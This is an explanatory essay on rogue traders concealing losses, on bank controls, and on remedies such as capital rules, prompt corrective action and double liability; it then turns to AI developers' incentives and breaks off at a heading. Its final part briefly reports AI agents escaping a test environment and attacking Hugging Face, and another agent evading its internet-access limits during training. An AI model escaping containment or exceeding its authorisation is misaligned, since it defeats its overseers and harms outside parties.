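Studies of other exchanges have found the opposite. Alex Frino and colleagues (2008) reported that traders on the Sydney Futures Exchange took more risk in the afternoon after a winning morning. Yu-Jane Liu and colleagues (2010) found the same among professional market makers in Taiwan. This is often called the house money effect, after gamblers who bet more freely with a casino's money than with their own. Kerviel's behaviour in January 2008 looks more like this effect than the Chicago pattern. The Chicago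 result is good evidence about traders in one market, but it doesn't hold for traders everywhere.

Alex Imas's *The Realization Effect* (2016) offers a reason why people chase some losses and become cautious after others. Imas gave participants $8 and let them bet up to $2 in each of four rounds. Each bet had a one-in-six chance of paying seven times the stake, and otherwise the stake was lost. Before the last round, some participants had to hand over the money they had lost so far, while others kept it until the end. Among participants who had lost money, those who had handed it over then bet less, and those who still held it bet more.

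Imas found the same difference in an online experiment, and argued that it could reconcile seemingly contradictory earlier studies. Christoph Merkle, Jan Müller-Dethard and Martin Weber (2021) later found the effect with bets that, like Imas's, offered a small chance of a large win, but not reliably with other bets. The stakes were also tiny, so the experiments are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

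If Imas is right, hiding a loss delays punishment and also encourages further reckless bets. A trader who reports a loss has to accept it, and his employer will probably make him close the position. If he hides it, it remains a loss on paper that the next trade might erase.

### The traders we never hear about

Even if hidden losses rarely ended in disaster, the famous cases would still suggest that they almost always do. Suppose 1,000 traders each hide a small loss and try to recover it by doubling, with the same odds as the gambler who could afford ten coin bets. On average, about 999 recover and one is ruined. Nobody investigates the 999, because they no longer have a loss to find. Only the failure gets an official report, so anyone who studies only official reports will conclude that the strategy always fails.

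The real odds are worse, since few traders can double a bet ten times without anyone noticing. Managers also catch some traders early and dismiss them quietly, so more small cases are missing from the public record. The record also depends heavily on when a trader is caught. If the bank had discovered Kerviel's trades on 31 December, it would have made €1.5 billion from them, despite the embarrassment.

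It is hard to find out how common concealment is. After Kerviel's arrest, Société Générale searched its share, bond, currency and commodity trading businesses around the world for other traders who had used his techniques, and found none. But this was only one bank, and its search might have missed someone who used a different method, such as selling customers' bonds, as Iguchi did.

A trader who recovers a hidden loss may also start again, as Leeson said he did in 1993. Rusnak won some money back in late 1999 and reduced his false options, but only for a few months. So the published cases exaggerate the danger of any single hidden loss, but they may fairly represent what happens to traders who hide losses repeatedly.

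### Separating trading from records

Banks have long known how to make this kind of fraud difficult. The most basic precaution is to separate trading from settlement, which Barings had thought unnecessary for Leeson. Daiwa didn't separate them either, so the statements that could have exposed Iguchi passed through his own department.

The other three banks did separate the jobs, but the separation was weaker in practice. At Société Générale, Kerviel's assistant belonged to the operations division and was supposed to be the first check on him. The assistant entered 115 of the suspicious trades. The bank suspected him of collusion but could not question him during the criminal investigation, and only Kerviel stood trial. At UBS, the operations staff saw their job as helping traders clear up discrepancies, and some hoped to become traders. At Allfirst, Rusnak berated the settlement staff and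 threatened to have some of them fired.

The staff who settle trades should also ask the other party to confirm each one, because a trader can invent a trade much more easily than he can fake the other party's confirmation. Rusnak persuaded an employee that his paired options needed no confirmation because no cash had changed hands. The supposed counterparties were in Asia, so checking would also have meant phoning them in the middle of the night.

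In December 2001 that employee's supervisor saw two unconfirmed trades on his desk and told him to check such trades in future. Nothing more happened for almost two months, until the supervisor found more unconfirmed trades at the end of January and insisted on telephone calls to the banks. The banks said they had no such options or did not trade them at all. Rusnak then produced twelve written confirmations, which he had made on his computer and saved in a file called "fake docs".

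The internal auditors could have found the false options much earlier. In August 2000 they checked 25 of the treasury's transactions, but only one was a currency option, and it was real. About half of the 63 currency options on the books were false. Checking two would have given the auditors about a 75 per cent chance of finding a false one, and checking five would have given them a chance of more than 95 per cent.

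Kerviel cancelled each false trade before confirmation was due and entered another. Some had a start date weeks away, and the bank did not confirm such trades until a few days before that date. Others were with a subsidiary, and the bank compared the two companies' records only once a month. Adoboli recorded trades with an unnamed internal counterparty, for which UBS's system required no matching entry from anyone else.

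Someone should therefore have been checking cancelled and altered trades as well as completed ones. Société Générale had no such check. UBS had built a system for it, but the report on exchange-traded funds went to Adoboli's former supervisor. The report on futures did not work until 26 August 2011, and after that it went only to the traders themselves.

### Limits, leave and daily prices

A limit on net positions does little to stop a trader who can invent trades. If he bets €49 billion on a rise and records fake bets of €49 billion on a fall, his recorded net position is zero, but his gross position, the sum of the two, is €98 billion. Kerviel's manager checked only that the desk's net position was within its limit. The bank had no control on very large gross positions, though its investigators thought one would probably have exposed him.

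A single gross limit for every trading desk would stop legitimate business, because some desks earn their money from large offsetting positions. A supervisor has to compare the size of a trader's positions with what that trader is supposed to be doing. Kerviel's job was mainly to trade warrants and hedge them, which did not require positions of tens of billions of euros.

Cash provides a similar check, because an exchange demands real money for real positions. From April 2007, Kerviel's main portfolio accounted for about a quarter of the deposits his division owed its broker in Frankfurt, and for up to 60 per cent in early November. A daily statement showed these figures, but the staff who received it were responsible only for paying the total. Rusnak also needed cash. In 2001 he raised $300 million by selling five real options, which amounted to borrowing from other banks, and then used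 false trades to remove the debts from Allfirst's books.

Compulsory leave gives someone else control of a trader's positions, usually for two weeks. False trades that need constant attention then expire or raise questions the trader isn't there to answer. A senior manager spoke to Kerviel four times in 2006 and 2007 about his reluctance to take holidays, but accepted his explanation that his father had died. Allfirst defeated the purpose of leave by letting Rusnak trade while he was on holiday.

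Finally, a bank can value every position each day at prices that the trader does not supply. At Allfirst, currency prices reached the control staff through Rusnak's own computer. An analyst noted in 2000 that "this is a failed procedure", and a colleague told her that the bank would not pay $10,000 for a separate feed. She later found that the figures for the yen and the euro had been diverted through other files. Allfirst took fourteen months from her first warning to fix the problem, and even then nobody checked whether Rusnak had been changing the prices. His changes had kept his reported losses within his monthly limit of $200,000.

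Kerviel and Adoboli exploited adjustments to the daily valuation. Société Générale let traders enter provisions to correct errors in its pricing models, but checked these provisions only at the end of the month. Kerviel usually cancelled his within days, including one of almost €1.5 billion in January 2008. Adoboli asked UBS's accountants to leave $1.6 billion of profits and losses out of the results in August 2011 alone. A junior accountant agreed without adequately questioning him or telling a superior.

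### Why warnings led nowhere

Société Générale counted 74 occasions when control staff had noticed something wrong with Kerviel's trades. It linked 39 of them directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly. Staff generally followed the rules, which required them to resolve any discrepancy they found. When Kerviel cancelled the suspicious trade, the discrepancy disappeared and they closed the case.

That nearly happened again in January 2008. On 7 January a risk report showed an enormous exposure to one counterparty, created by false trades that Kerviel had entered to hide his profit. An employee asked him to explain it and later admitted that she had not understood his answer. He cancelled the trades on 9 January, and the risk department considered the matter closed. But the finance department had received a copy of the data on 8 January to calculate how much capital the bank needed. A week later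 the trades appeared in that calculation, and Kerviel could not remove them. Colleagues kept asking questions until one of them suggested contacting the supposed counterparty directly, which led to his discovery.

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Nobody has counted how many similar alerts concerned honest traders. At UBS, Adoboli's desk had such a long record of discrepancies that junior staff expected them. Société Générale's trading volumes had doubled in a year, while its settlement team was short-staffed. *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*, an article on two inquiries into the loss, quotes PricewaterhouseCoopers on the "mismatch" between the resources for control and the amount of trading.

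But managers ignored some warnings that they could have recognized at the time. Kerviel's immediate boss left in January 2007, and the bank took two and a half months to replace him. In March, Kerviel approved the results of his own main portfolio. In 2011, Adoboli's desk exceeded its risk limits four times in about three weeks. Once, the supervisor congratulated the desk on its profit, although he added that it needed permission to exceed the limits. When Allfirst's staff could not confirm Rusnak's trades, Rusnak's manager warned that if Rusnak resigned, the loss of his profits would force job cuts in their department.

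Apparent profits gave managers a reason to trust all three men, but sudden profits should have made the managers suspicious. Revenue at Adoboli's desk rose from $9 million in all of 2010 to $52 million in the second quarter of 2011, far faster than its risk limits, and nobody in charge of the desk asked how. A French appeal court later decided that Société Générale's "multiple faults" had played a major and decisive role in the Kerviel affair. According to Mediapart's *French court slashes SocGen trader Jérôme Kerviel's damages to bank*, the court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million.

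Knowing about earlier cases did not protect UBS. After Kerviel's arrest, it reviewed its own defences, and in July 2008 it reported no weakness that a rogue trader could exploit systematically over a long period. Adoboli was hiding trades by that December. The review had suggested a closer look at the exchange-traded funds business, where he worked, but in 2010 UBS decided this was unnecessary because its auditors had recently covered the desk.

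### Would leniency bring losses to light earlier?

All these controls try to catch someone who is already hiding something. A bank could also make it less frightening to admit the first loss. Suppose a trader expects a penalty of D if he owns up and F if the bank catches him later, and thinks he can recover the loss undetected with probability q. Ignoring any bonus, he does better to confess when

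D < (1 − q)F.

If F is 100 and q is 0.6, he confesses only if D, the penalty for confessing, is below 40. A bank that dismisses anyone who breaks a limit might set D at 80, so he would keep quiet. If he would lose only his bonus and get a reprimand, D might be 20, and he would confess.

The penalties traders face once they are caught also do little to discourage further bets. Courts sentenced Iguchi to four years in prison, Rusnak to seven and a half, and Kerviel to five, with two suspended. Adoboli received sentences of four and seven years, to be served concurrently, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2015). Kerviel lost the most and had the shortest time to serve. These cases come from three countries with different laws, but they fit the earlier argument that a trader who has already hidden a large loss risks little by making it larger.

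A trader who expects leniency may take more unauthorised risks. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994) showed that encouraging confession need not weaken deterrence. If the penalty for confessing is just below what an offender would expect to suffer by keeping quiet, he has a reason to confess but almost no extra reason to offend. In the example, that penalty would be slightly under 40. A bank can't know what each trader thinks his chances are, so it would sometimes set the penalty too high or too low.

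The best evidence that leniency can work comes from price-fixing. In 1993 the US Department of Justice began to guarantee immunity to the first company that confessed to a cartel before an investigation started. Nathan Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, estimated from the pattern of discoveries that the change reduced cartel formation by 59 per cent and raised the detection rate by 62 per cent. Leniency would probably have less effect on a trader who works alone, because he doesn't have to worry, as members of a cartel do, that someone else will confess first.

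American aviation offers a closer parallel for honest mistakes. Pilots who report a violation to a confidential system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, provided the violation was accidental. The system collects many reports, but it is hard to show how many accidents it has prevented. A similar rule might help a trader who has made a costly error and is tempted to hide it, but it would not cover someone like Kerviel, who built his positions on purpose.

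There seems to be no good study of whether banks that treat early confessions leniently suffer fewer large frauds, and the individual cases are ambiguous. In July 2005 Kerviel's manager found him holding about €10 million of Allianz shares overnight without permission and reprimanded him informally. This leniency did not stop him, but he had not confessed to anything, and the manager did not look for the false trades hiding the position. A bank that forgives a breach needs to check what else the trader has done and make him close the position.

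A bank's managers may have their own reasons to stay silent. After Iguchi confessed in July 1995, Daiwa hid the loss from American regulators for about two months. It later pleaded guilty to criminal charges, paid a fine of $340 million and had to close its American business. UBS reported Adoboli promptly, and the FSA counted this in its favour but decided that the bank's record of earlier failings cancelled out the credit. UBS's fine was reduced from £42.4 million to £29.7 million only because it settled early.

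## Which remedies stop insolvent banks from gambling?

Barings' owners had good reason to stop Leeson, so better controls inside the bank could have protected them. When the owners gain from a bad bet, someone outside the bank has to stop them. Governments have tried making owners hold more capital, closing weak banks sooner, refusing to rescue them, and charging owners or managers for the losses.

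### Capital requirements

In the worked example, where the bet adds 50 with probability 0.2 and otherwise subtracts 30, owners refuse it if their bank's net worth is above 12.5. A rule requiring slightly more than that would stop the bet. But if they could find a bet that added 100 with the same probability, they would refuse it only if net worth were above 25. Regulators therefore require more capital against riskier assets, but a bank can get around this by finding assets that are riskier than the rules assume.

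A capital rule also works best before a bank gets into trouble. If a bank with a net worth of 12.5 loses 10, its owners want the bet again, and they must put in another 10 to meet the rule. They may well do so if the bank has good prospects. If the bank's net worth were −10, they would have to put in 22.5, and few owners would agree. They might hide the loss instead, as some Portuguese banks did when regulators raised their capital requirements in 2011.

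Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, showed that capital rules can also weaken another reason for caution, the future profits a bank would lose by failing. Shareholders expect a higher return on their capital than the bank can earn by lending it, so extra capital reduces those profits and with them the bank's charter value.

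In their model, a bank chooses each year between sound loans and a gamble. It chooses sound loans if

extra profit from gambling this year ≤ chance of failure × present value of future profits.

Suppose sound loans return 6 per cent. The gamble returns 12 per cent four times in five and otherwise loses 30 per cent, so its average return is 3.6 per cent. Shareholders want 10 per cent on their capital. A higher interest rate on deposits reduces the bank's future profits and makes the gamble more tempting. For these numbers, the model gives the highest deposit rate at which the bank still prefers sound loans.

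| What owners would pay now for a profit of 1 next year | Bank with no capital | Bank with capital of 10% of deposits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| 0.97 | 5.3% | 5.1% |

In the first row, capital helps. If competition pushed deposit rates to 4 per cent, the bank without capital would gamble and the bank with capital would not. In the second row, the owners care more about future profits, so the cost of capital encourages gambling more than the extra money at stake discourages it. This combination is probably unusual, because owners who want 10 per cent on their capital would normally value a profit of 1 next year at about 0.91. Hellmann and colleagues also assume for most of their analysis that capital makes banks safer.

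They also argue that competition for deposits can lead banks to gamble. A bank with no capital that pays 3.6 per cent earns 2.4 on each 100 of deposits from sound loans, or an average of 6.7 in the first year from gambling. The risk to its future profits is only just enough to deter it. But a bank that plans to gamble gains more from each extra deposit, so it can profit by offering savers a slightly better rate and gambling with all the money. A capital requirement must be high enough to prevent this too. Hellmann and colleagues showed that a government could require less capital and still give savers the same return if it also capped deposit rates.

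Proponents of caps on deposit interest rates acknowledged their drawbacks. Banks that can't compete on interest may spend the money on advertising, new branches or gifts such as toasters. Savers can move their money elsewhere, as Americans did when they left thrifts for money market funds. The government also has to choose the right rate. The proponents' model assumes that a regulator closes every insolvent bank at the end of each year, so it supports using caps to keep sound banks sound but offers little help with insolvent banks that are still operating.

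### Prompt corrective action

Since 1991, an American rule called prompt corrective action has required supervisors to restrict and then close a bank as its capital falls. Congress wanted to limit the discretion that had let supervisors keep insolvent thrifts open. The table shows two of the capital ratios in force in 2011. Regulators have since raised some of the risk-weighted ratios.

| Category | Core capital (% of assets) | Total capital (% of risk-weighted assets) | Main mandatory steps |
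|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5 or more | 10 or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4 or more | 8 or more | No brokered deposits without the FDIC's permission |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4 | Below 8 | No dividends or brokered deposits; limits on growth; a plan to restore capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3 | Below 6 | Also limits on deposit rates and officers' pay, new capital, and changes in management |
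| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2 or less | Any | Closure within 90 days, unless the supervisor and the FDIC agree on a better course |

These thresholds are too low to remove the temptation to gamble. With a net worth of 6, the bank in the example would have core capital of 5.7 per cent of assets, enough for the top category on that ratio, yet the bet would still raise its owners' expected receipts from 6 to 11.2. The rule works mainly by limiting a weak bank's opportunities to gamble. Empire Savings could not have grown as fast as it did without brokered deposits and high interest rates.

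The rule's first severe test came after 2007. In their *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve found that supervisors had generally obeyed it. Supervisors closed 105 of 117 critically undercapitalised banks within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days. In the 1980s, many insolvent thrifts had stayed open for years.

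The inspectors concluded that the rule had helped to stop troubled banks from trying risky strategies to recover. This is plausible, because the restrictions stopped the banks from taking brokered deposits and growing. But the inspectors did not compare these banks with similar ones that faced no restrictions, so we don't know how many would otherwise have gambled.

Bank failures were still expensive when regulators closed the banks on time. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), a review by the audit office of Congress, examined 569 banks that became undercapitalised between 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, all at a loss to the insurer, and the median loss was 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without first becoming undercapitalised, with a median loss of 29.1 per cent. After allowing for differences in the banks' finances, GAO estimated that the rule reduced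 losses by 1 to 3 per cent of assets, but this effect was not statistically significant. The comparison is also weak because the 25 banks were larger and may have relied more on unstable funding.

The size of the losses is more revealing. If a bank's accounts are accurate and a supervisor closes it when its equity is 2 per cent of assets, the insurer should lose little beyond the cost of selling those assets. A loss of more than a quarter of the bank's assets means the accounts greatly overstated the assets' value or the assets lost much of their value afterwards.

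Both probably happened. The inspectors found that banks had been slow to record losses. Of 314 undercapitalised banks that the FDIC supervised, 69 had to correct their reports, usually after an examination and usually to show less capital. The system was designed for banks that decline gradually, but only 22 of 108 failed banks passed through all three of the lowest capital categories. Twenty went straight from well or adequately capitalised to critically undercapitalised. Examiners typically gave a failing bank one of their two worst ratings 275 days before it closed, but it became undercapitalised only 107 days before.

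Other measures would have given earlier warning. GAO found that a one-standard-deviation increase in overdue loans and repossessed property raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from 2.8 to 7.8 per cent. When GAO combined several such measures, the estimated one-year failure risk in early 2008 averaged about 20 per cent for banks that later failed without becoming undercapitalised, compared with 3 per cent for healthy banks. But if that estimate is accurate, four in five banks with a 20 per cent risk will survive the year. Closing them all would destroy many that could have recovered, so such a warning is a better reason to restrict a bank's growth than to close it.

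GAO had already proposed triggers for earlier action. In *Bank Supervision* (1991), it judged that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases, and recommended automatic action against specific unsafe practices. Congress adopted a version of this that required numerical standards for loan quality and earnings, but dropped that requirement in 1994 after complaints about the burden on banks. Supervisors issued guidelines instead and seldom used them. The inspectors general also reported that supervisors still struggled to restrain a bank while its risky business was making money.

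### Silicon Valley Bank looked well capitalised

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without ever becoming undercapitalised on paper. At the end of 2022, its parent company reported equity of about $16 billion, more than 7 per cent of its assets. But the bonds the bank classified as held to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their recorded value, because interest rates had risen. Subtracting that loss, before tax, would have left equity of about $1 billion, or less than 1 per cent of assets. A supervisor must normally close a bank when its equity falls to 2 per cent of assets.

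The accounting rules had also hidden the losses on thrifts' old mortgages forty years earlier. This time most depositors risked losing money if they waited, because around 94 per cent of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit. On 8 March the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling other bonds and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion on 10 March, when regulators closed the bank.

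The bank's supervisors had noticed some of the problems. That April, the Federal Reserve reviewed its own conduct and reported that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. They included weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk and in its ability to meet withdrawals. The Fed concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. Because the bank had plenty of capital on paper, the capital rule left it to supervisors to decide how hard to push.

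One remedy is to value banks' loans and securities at market prices at least once a quarter, as Thomson and Todd (1990) proposed in *Rethinking and Living with the Limits of Bank Regulation*. That would have been easy for Silicon Valley Bank, because most of its bonds were of kinds that investors trade every day. It would be much harder for the construction loans that ruined many banks after 2007, because few people buy and sell such loans.

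Bankers also object that market prices can make a sound bank look insolvent. When interest rates rise, the bank's bonds lose value, but its low-interest deposits become more valuable to it. This is a fair point as long as the depositors stay, but at Silicon Valley Bank they left once they learned of the losses.

### Refusing to rescue banks

A government can also try to change what owners expect to happen if their bank fails. *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard* (Sharma, 2022) studies what happened when the United States stopped helping failed thrifts to stay open. The thrift insurer had helped nearly 70 per cent of them, which left their shareholders with at least part of their stake. In February 1989 the president announced that a new agency would take over, and at first this agency could only close or sell failed thrifts. There were 158 rescues in 1988, three in 1989 and none afterwards.

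The change threatened shareholders much more than the depositors who owned mutual thrifts, because deposit insurance covered those depositors either way. Sharma therefore compared how the two kinds of thrift changed their investments before and after 1989. Thrifts with shareholders moved towards securities and away from loans on apartment buildings, which she classed as risky. Sharma estimated that without the change these thrifts would have made $3.6 billion in business and apartment loans instead of $1.1 billion, and would have held almost none of the $4.5 billion in securities they acquired.

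This is useful but limited evidence that owners respond when they no longer expect a rescue. Thrifts with shareholders also increased their construction and land loans relative to mutuals, the same kinds of loans that had caused so much trouble. The 1989 law tightened capital rules as well. Comparing the two groups removes any effect the new rules had on both equally, but not any extra effect on thrifts with shareholders. The amounts were also small for an industry with more than $1 trillion of assets.

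Refusing help can encourage gambling. Sharma cites a model by Tito Cordella and Eduardo Levy Yeyati in which a government rescues banks hurt by a general slump but not those that fail through their own bad decisions. The owners then have a better chance of keeping the bank's future profits, so they protect those profits by taking fewer risks. But the thrift insurer seems to have helped thrifts in both situations.

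The refusal in 1989 was credible because the old insurer was insolvent and the new agency lacked the authority to help. Governments usually have more choice, and some officials told GAO that large banks were more likely than small ones to get money or time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the government protected every depositor but let shareholders lose their investment. That preserved shareholders' reason to be careful but gave large depositors less reason to watch their banks.

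Thomson and Todd wanted to give depositors more to lose. They suggested fully insuring only the first $10,000 of a deposit and partly insuring the rest, at a time when the average insured account held about $8,000. They warned that the government must first close or recapitalise insolvent banks, because otherwise a sudden cut in insurance would cause runs. A government that has delayed closing insolvent banks will therefore find it hard to use this remedy.

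### Double liability

Until the 1930s, American law made many bank shareholders pay some of the losses when their bank failed. Under double liability, a shareholder in a failed national bank lost his investment and could also owe up to the face value of his shares. Many states had similar rules for the banks they chartered. Congress ended double liability for new national bank shares in 1933, when it created federal deposit insurance, and later let banks end it for older shares.

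Suppose the owners in the worked example must pay up to 10 towards any shortfall. They can afford it, and the bank can take the same bet as before.

| Bank's net worth | Owners' gain from the bet, no extra liability | Owners' gain from the bet, liable for up to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | −2 |
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| −10 | 8 | 10 |

The extra liability stops the owners from betting at a net worth of 5, but makes the bet more attractive at −10, because they will owe the full 10 if they do nothing and only a win can save them from paying. Limited extra liability of this kind is a good way to keep a solvent bank cautious, but it can make the owners of a deeply insolvent bank more reckless.

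The historical evidence mostly favours stricter liability. In *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking* (1998), Benjamin Esty found that American banks with stricter liability in the early 1900s held fewer risky assets. They were also less likely to add to them when their net worth fell, which is the behaviour most relevant to gambling for resurrection.

Richard Grossman's *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (2001) compared states with and without the rule and also found that it made banks safer, though not during severe financial distress. More recent work on the Great Depression by Felipe Aldunate, Dirk Jenter, Arthur Korteweg and Peter Koudijs contradicts that exception. They compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighbouring states and found that those whose shareholders had only limited liability were 29 per cent more likely to get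 into distress. Comparing neighbours makes it less likely that differences between local economies explain the result.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, 2021) compares bankers by when they married rather than by state. In New England after the Civil War, a banker could owe money personally if his bank failed. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Banks run by men who married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital, were more likely to evergreen loans and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was largest where the wife was wealthy, as we would expect if personal liability was the cause.

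Collecting the money from shareholders was difficult. Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller (1992) found that receivers of failed national banks recovered only about half of what they demanded. A shareholder who expected a failure could try to sell his shares to someone with no money, so a 1913 law kept sellers liable if the bank failed within sixty days of the sale.

### Owners too poor to be deterred

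Removing the limit on liability would not solve the problem if the owners had little money. Suppose the bank has assets of 90 and its owners must cover any shortfall from their own wealth, W. If they do nothing, they pay 10 and keep W − 10. If they bet and win, they have W + 40. If they lose, the shortfall is 40, which takes everything they have as long as W is no more than 40. They refuse the bet when

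W − 10 > 0.2 × (W + 40),

which works out as W > 22.5.

| Owners' own wealth | What they keep with no bet | What they keep on average with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 22.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 30 | 16 |

An owner with 22.5 would have 12.5 left after covering the shortfall of 10. That is the same stake at which the owners of a solvent bank stop betting. An owner with 10 or less loses everything even if he does nothing, so the law can't impose any further penalty on him if he gambles and loses.

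Steven Shavell analysed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), where "judgment-proof" describes someone with too little wealth to pay for the harm he causes. Shavell pointed out that such a person treats any loss above his wealth as equal to it, so he takes too little care and does too much of the dangerous activity. The owner with 10 would lose the same amount whether he caused a shortfall of 40 or 400.

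A regulator can deal with part of this by collecting the money in advance. Thomson and Todd suggested making the shareholders of large banks buy a set amount of the bank's subordinated debt, which is repaid only after depositors. Shareholders could instead post a surety bond, which is another company's promise to pay if the bank fails. An owner could not then escape payment by hiding or spending his wealth. The bond's issuer would also have a reason to inspect the bank and charge more for risky behaviour.

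The bond still has to be large enough to deter gambling. A bond of 10 would have little effect on the owners of a bank with a net worth of −10, who would expect to lose it anyway. No surety company would knowingly sell a cheap bond to an insolvent bank, so the owners must post it while the bank is sound.

### Deferred pay and clawbacks

Managers, not shareholders, choose most of a bank's bets. A bank can hold back part of a manager's bonus for several years and cancel it if the profits prove false or the bank fails. With a clawback, it can also recover money it has already paid. From 2016, British rules made the most senior bankers wait between three and seven years for much of their bonus.

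Suppose a manager gets a tenth of any win. The bet adds 50 with probability 0.2, so her average bonus is 1. At a solvent bank with a net worth of 5, the bet also gives her an 80 per cent chance of losing her deferred pay. If that pay is more than 1.25, the expected loss outweighs the bonus, even if she doesn't care about keeping her job. At the bank with a net worth of −10, she will lose her deferred pay unless the bet wins, so it gives her another reason to gamble. A regulator could weaken that incentive by letting managers keep some of their deferred pay if they report the insolvency promptly.

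Bankers often took money out of their firms before the 2008 crisis, and clawbacks might have recovered some of it. In *The Wages of Failure*, Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann (2010) calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns collected about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion, before both firms collapsed. These payments do not prove that the executives expected a collapse.

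Paying managers in shares is not a good remedy. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz (2011) found that banks whose chief executives' incentives were more closely aligned with shareholders' interests did no better in the financial crisis, and found some evidence that they did worse. This makes sense if shareholders themselves gain from risk. Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal (2015) found that banks were safer when more of the chief executive's wealth was in pensions and deferred pay, which the executive could lose if the bank failed. But this may be because cautious banks choose to pay their managers that way.

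Clawbacks also need a trigger. An American rule adopted in 2022 requires listed companies to recover bonuses paid on the basis of incorrect accounts, even if the executives did nothing wrong. Silicon Valley Bank recorded its bonds legally, so its hidden losses would not have triggered such a rule. A trigger based on the bank's failure would be harder to avoid, but it would also punish managers for bad luck, and they might demand higher pay in return.

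### What every remedy needs

A remedy needs a measure of distress that the bank cannot easily fake. Prompt corrective action relied on reported capital, so it often took effect only a few months before a bank failed. Market prices are harder to manipulate than reported capital. Overdue loans give earlier warning, but banks can disguise them by lending borrowers the money to pay. Supervisors do better with several measures, some from outside the bank, because it is harder to fake them all than to fake one.

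Closing insolvent banks early also requires an authority that is able and willing to act. The thrift insurer had too little money to close insolvent thrifts, and its officials had career reasons to wait. Thomson and Todd point to the clearinghouses that American banks ran before the Federal Reserve. Members would share the losses if one of them failed, so they had good reason to close weak members early. A modern supervisor does not bear the losses personally, which is why Congress set a 90-day deadline. Applying that deadline still requires an accurate measure of capital.

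Finally, someone has to act before the gambler has nothing left to lose. In the example, owners refuse the bet as long as their net worth, their charter and any personal wealth at stake total more than 12.5. Higher capital, liability and deferred pay can all raise that total, but only if they are in place early. Once a bank is deeply insolvent, a modest penalty for failure makes a win more valuable, so the supervisor has to cut off the money for new bets or take control.

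## Which of these remedies can work on companies that develop AI?

A company that develops AI has no insured depositors, but its shareholders have limited liability. If one of its systems did more damage than the company could pay for, the victims would bear the rest. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, gives the example of a system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Because of this judgment-proof problem, the company would have no financial reason to care how much more harm it might do beyond that point.

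### A solvent company can still take a bad bet

Suppose a company with no debts is deciding whether to release a new system before finishing the safety tests. There is a 90 per cent chance that the release adds 50 to the company's value. Otherwise the system causes an accident that costs outsiders 1,000, and the company pays for the damage up to the value it had before the release.

| Company's worth | Owners' average gain from the release | Outsiders' average unpaid loss |
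|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 90 |
| 450 | 0 | 55 |
| 1,000 | −55 | 0 |

The release destroys 55 on average in every row, but the owners refuse it only if the company is worth more than 450. A bank's shortfall can't be much larger than its debts, but an AI company could cause harm many times its own value, so a bad bet can attract its owners even when the company is rich.

A rich company that takes this bet is not gambling for resurrection, because it has no loss to recover. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to a bank's distress may be falling behind rivals. A developer whose systems are no longer among the best could lose customers, researchers and investors long before its accounts show a problem. Its managers might then decide that only a risky release can save it.

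But a company that is behind its competitors may still be solvent and worth a great deal, and it can sell itself or settle for a narrower business. Its investors have no government guarantee, so they can refuse to fund a desperate plan, although they have less reason to refuse if the harm would fall on outsiders. Most weak commercial banks became more cautious in the year after they got into trouble, and there is no good reason to assume AI companies would do the opposite.

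The theoretical evidence is also mixed. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two competitors who each choose between making a technology safe and winning the race to build it. The weaker competitor tends to neglect safety more. However, the two compete less if both can see that they are far apart, and the danger is greatest when they discover that they are close. This would make the developer just behind the leader the most worrying, whereas the most worrying bank is the one with no safe way to recover. The model has not been checked against the behaviour of real AI companies.

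### What two companies did about pausing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

The change shows that a developer's competitive position can affect how much caution it will promise, but not that Anthropic was in distress or took a dangerous bet. A careful company can reasonably argue that stopping alone would only help less careful ones. A company that wanted to gamble would make the same argument, so we cannot tell from a policy's wording which kind of company wrote it.

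OpenAI, by contrast, paused training of its most capable models after two incidents. In July, a group of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, another agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorisation in internal tests.

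So a leading developer will sometimes give up time and revenue during a race. But OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny and had plenty to lose from another incident, so its decision is weak evidence of what a developer would do if it were running out of money or far behind. OpenAI also chose when to stop and kept control over when to start again.

Anthropic's later conduct is another reason not to read too much into written pledges. The company weakened its promise to pause. Nine months later, by 30 November, it had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*.

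### Punitive damages for a disaster that has not happened

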